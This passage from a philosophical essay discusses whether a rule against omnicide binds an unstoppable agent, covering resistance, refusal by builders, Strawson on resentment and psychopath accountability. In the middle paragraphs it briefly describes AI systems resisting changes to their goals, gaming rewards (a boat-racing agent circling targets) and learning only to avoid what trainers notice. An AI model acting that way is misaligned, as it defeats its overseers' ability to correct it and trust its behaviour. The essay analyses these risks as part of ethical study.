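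If omnicide is wrong, others may use force to prevent it, and the destroyer cannot fairly complain when they do. In the standard case the defenders are bound to fail, but this does not make resistance wrong. A woman who struggles against an attacker she cannot beat does not wrong him. Hopelessness matters more when resistance would harm someone else, because defenders can hardly justify killing a bystander in an attempt they know will achieve nothing.

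Few agents are unstoppable from the start. Somebody may have to build or train the agent, pay for its equipment or let it out of a laboratory, and the prohibition gives these people a reason to refuse. They also have a selfish reason, since they would die with everyone else, but it may be too weak. For example, an engineer could become rich by building a machine with one chance in ten thousand of killing everyone. If she considers only her own interests, she might accept that risk, as people do for dangerous jobs, even though the expected number of deaths in a population of eight billion is 800,000.

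One person's refusal may not be enough if someone less scrupulous takes the job. Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI systems with weaker moral limits. For example, a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so companies that use the first may do better. He therefore recommends combining careful design with regulation and other institutions, so that each safeguard can catch failures the others miss.

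People can also try to give an agent an aversion to killing before it becomes powerful. Fyfe thinks praise and blame work only on malleable desires, and Häggström's example of the paperclip machine suggests why it is best to start early. Once an agent judges every proposed change by its existing goal, it will resist changes that threaten that goal. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that an agent's final goal might drift towards one of several stable goals. If so, designers would need to start the agent close enough to a good one.

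Training can easily teach the wrong lesson. Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris that received a steak in 1908 for rescuing a drowning child from the Seine. People kept rewarding it with steaks for further rescues until they realised that it was pushing children into the river. In a boat-racing game, an AI system trained to score points by hitting targets circled the same three repeatedly, crashing into other boats, catching fire and never finishing the course. An agent trained not to kill might similarly learn only to avoid whatever its trainers notice. If the training works, though, the agent need not accept any argument against omnicide, because its designers have already accepted one and trained it accordingly.

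### Blaming an agent outside any shared moral life

If the victims had time to react, they would resent the agent destroying them. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, asks when such a reaction makes sense. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he does it by accident or out of contempt, but you will resent it much more if he does it out of contempt. Resentment is a response to other people's ill will or indifference towards us, and moral indignation is a similar response on behalf of others. Both reflect a demand that people show one another some basic regard.

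Strawson describes two kinds of plea that weaken resentment. In the first, we deny that someone showed ill will, because he did not know what he was doing or was pushed. The destroyer cannot make this plea, since it is well informed and acts freely. In the second, we say that someone is only a child, or is severely deluded, and so should not face the ordinary demand for regard. Strawson thinks we then tend to take an "objective attitude", treating him as someone to manage, cure or avoid. We may still fear or pity him, but "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

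Strawson says we also see people in this way if they wholly lack a moral sense and so never feel obliged, guilty or remorseful. To the extent that we see someone in this way, we do not regard him as a member of the moral community. An agent that kills us to get metal and has never felt guilty seems to fit this description. We would have to treat it as we treat a flood, except that it could make plans. As with Harman's view of "ought", the more callous the agent is, the less our ordinary moral criticism applies to it.

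Many destroyers do not fit the description. R. N. Smart's world-exploder feels obliged to end suffering, so we can argue with him about whether killing people is the way to do it. An agent that hates us for what we have done to the planet already holds us responsible for our acts, and can hardly object if we hold it responsible for its own. Other agents may feel guilt towards their own kind but none towards us. We can resent them for leaving us out of their moral life, as slaves could resent a master who was scrupulously fair to other masters.

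The debate over psychopaths suggests a partial answer for an agent with no moral sense at all. *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* separates attributability (whether an act expresses the agent's character) from accountability (whether the agent is a proper target of blame and resentment). Exterminating humanity would express the destroyer's character, so we could call the destroyer callous or cruel. But it may lack what Talbert (2021) calls moral competence, the ability to recognise and respond to moral considerations. It can recognise that we suffer, but may be unable to respond to our suffering as a reason to stop. Whether it would still be accountable depends partly on whether blameworthiness requires moral competence, and philosophers disagree about that.

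Some philosophers justify blame by its usefulness in regulating behaviour. On that view, blaming an agent that will not listen is pointless unless others hear and learn from it. Strawson thinks this leaves out something vital, because blame expresses our demand for regard and is part of ordinary human relationships. He doubts that we could give up such reactions even if a theory implied that we should. If he is right, the victims could reasonably resent the destroyer in their last minutes, though it would do no good. But McGeer (2014) reads Strawson's own defence of responsibility as consequentialist, so his defence may rely on the usefulness of blame more than it appears to.

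### Whether a rule that stops nobody is empty

A sceptic may say that the rule against killing everyone is empty, because the only agent able to do so will ignore it.

The usual reply is that breaking a rule does not refute it, because rules state what people must do rather than predict what they will do. A driver who speeds has not shown that there is no speed limit, and he could not have broken the limit if there were none.

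The sceptic can answer that a law needs some effect to remain in force. We might well say that a speed limit had lapsed if every driver had ignored it for a century and no police officer had ever enforced it. But a moral rule does not obviously depend on obedience. Slavery would still be wrong in a society where everyone accepted it. Philosophers who ground morality in actual agreements, as Harman does, cannot say this so easily, but most others can. In any case, the rule against omnicide is mainly the rule against killing applied to everyone at once, and billions of people obey that rule every day.

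The destroyer also differs from things that cannot follow rules, because it understands what we ask and nobody is forcing it to kill. Forbidding the moon to block the sun would be empty, since the moon can neither understand the order nor change its path.

The sceptic is right that the rule will not protect us from such an agent, so people who want protection have to act while they can still control it. But suppose two castaways live on an island that nobody will ever visit, and the stronger one murders the other for his share of the water. He did wrong even though no one could have stopped him and no one is left to condemn him. The same would be true if he had killed eight billion people and left nobody alive anywhere.
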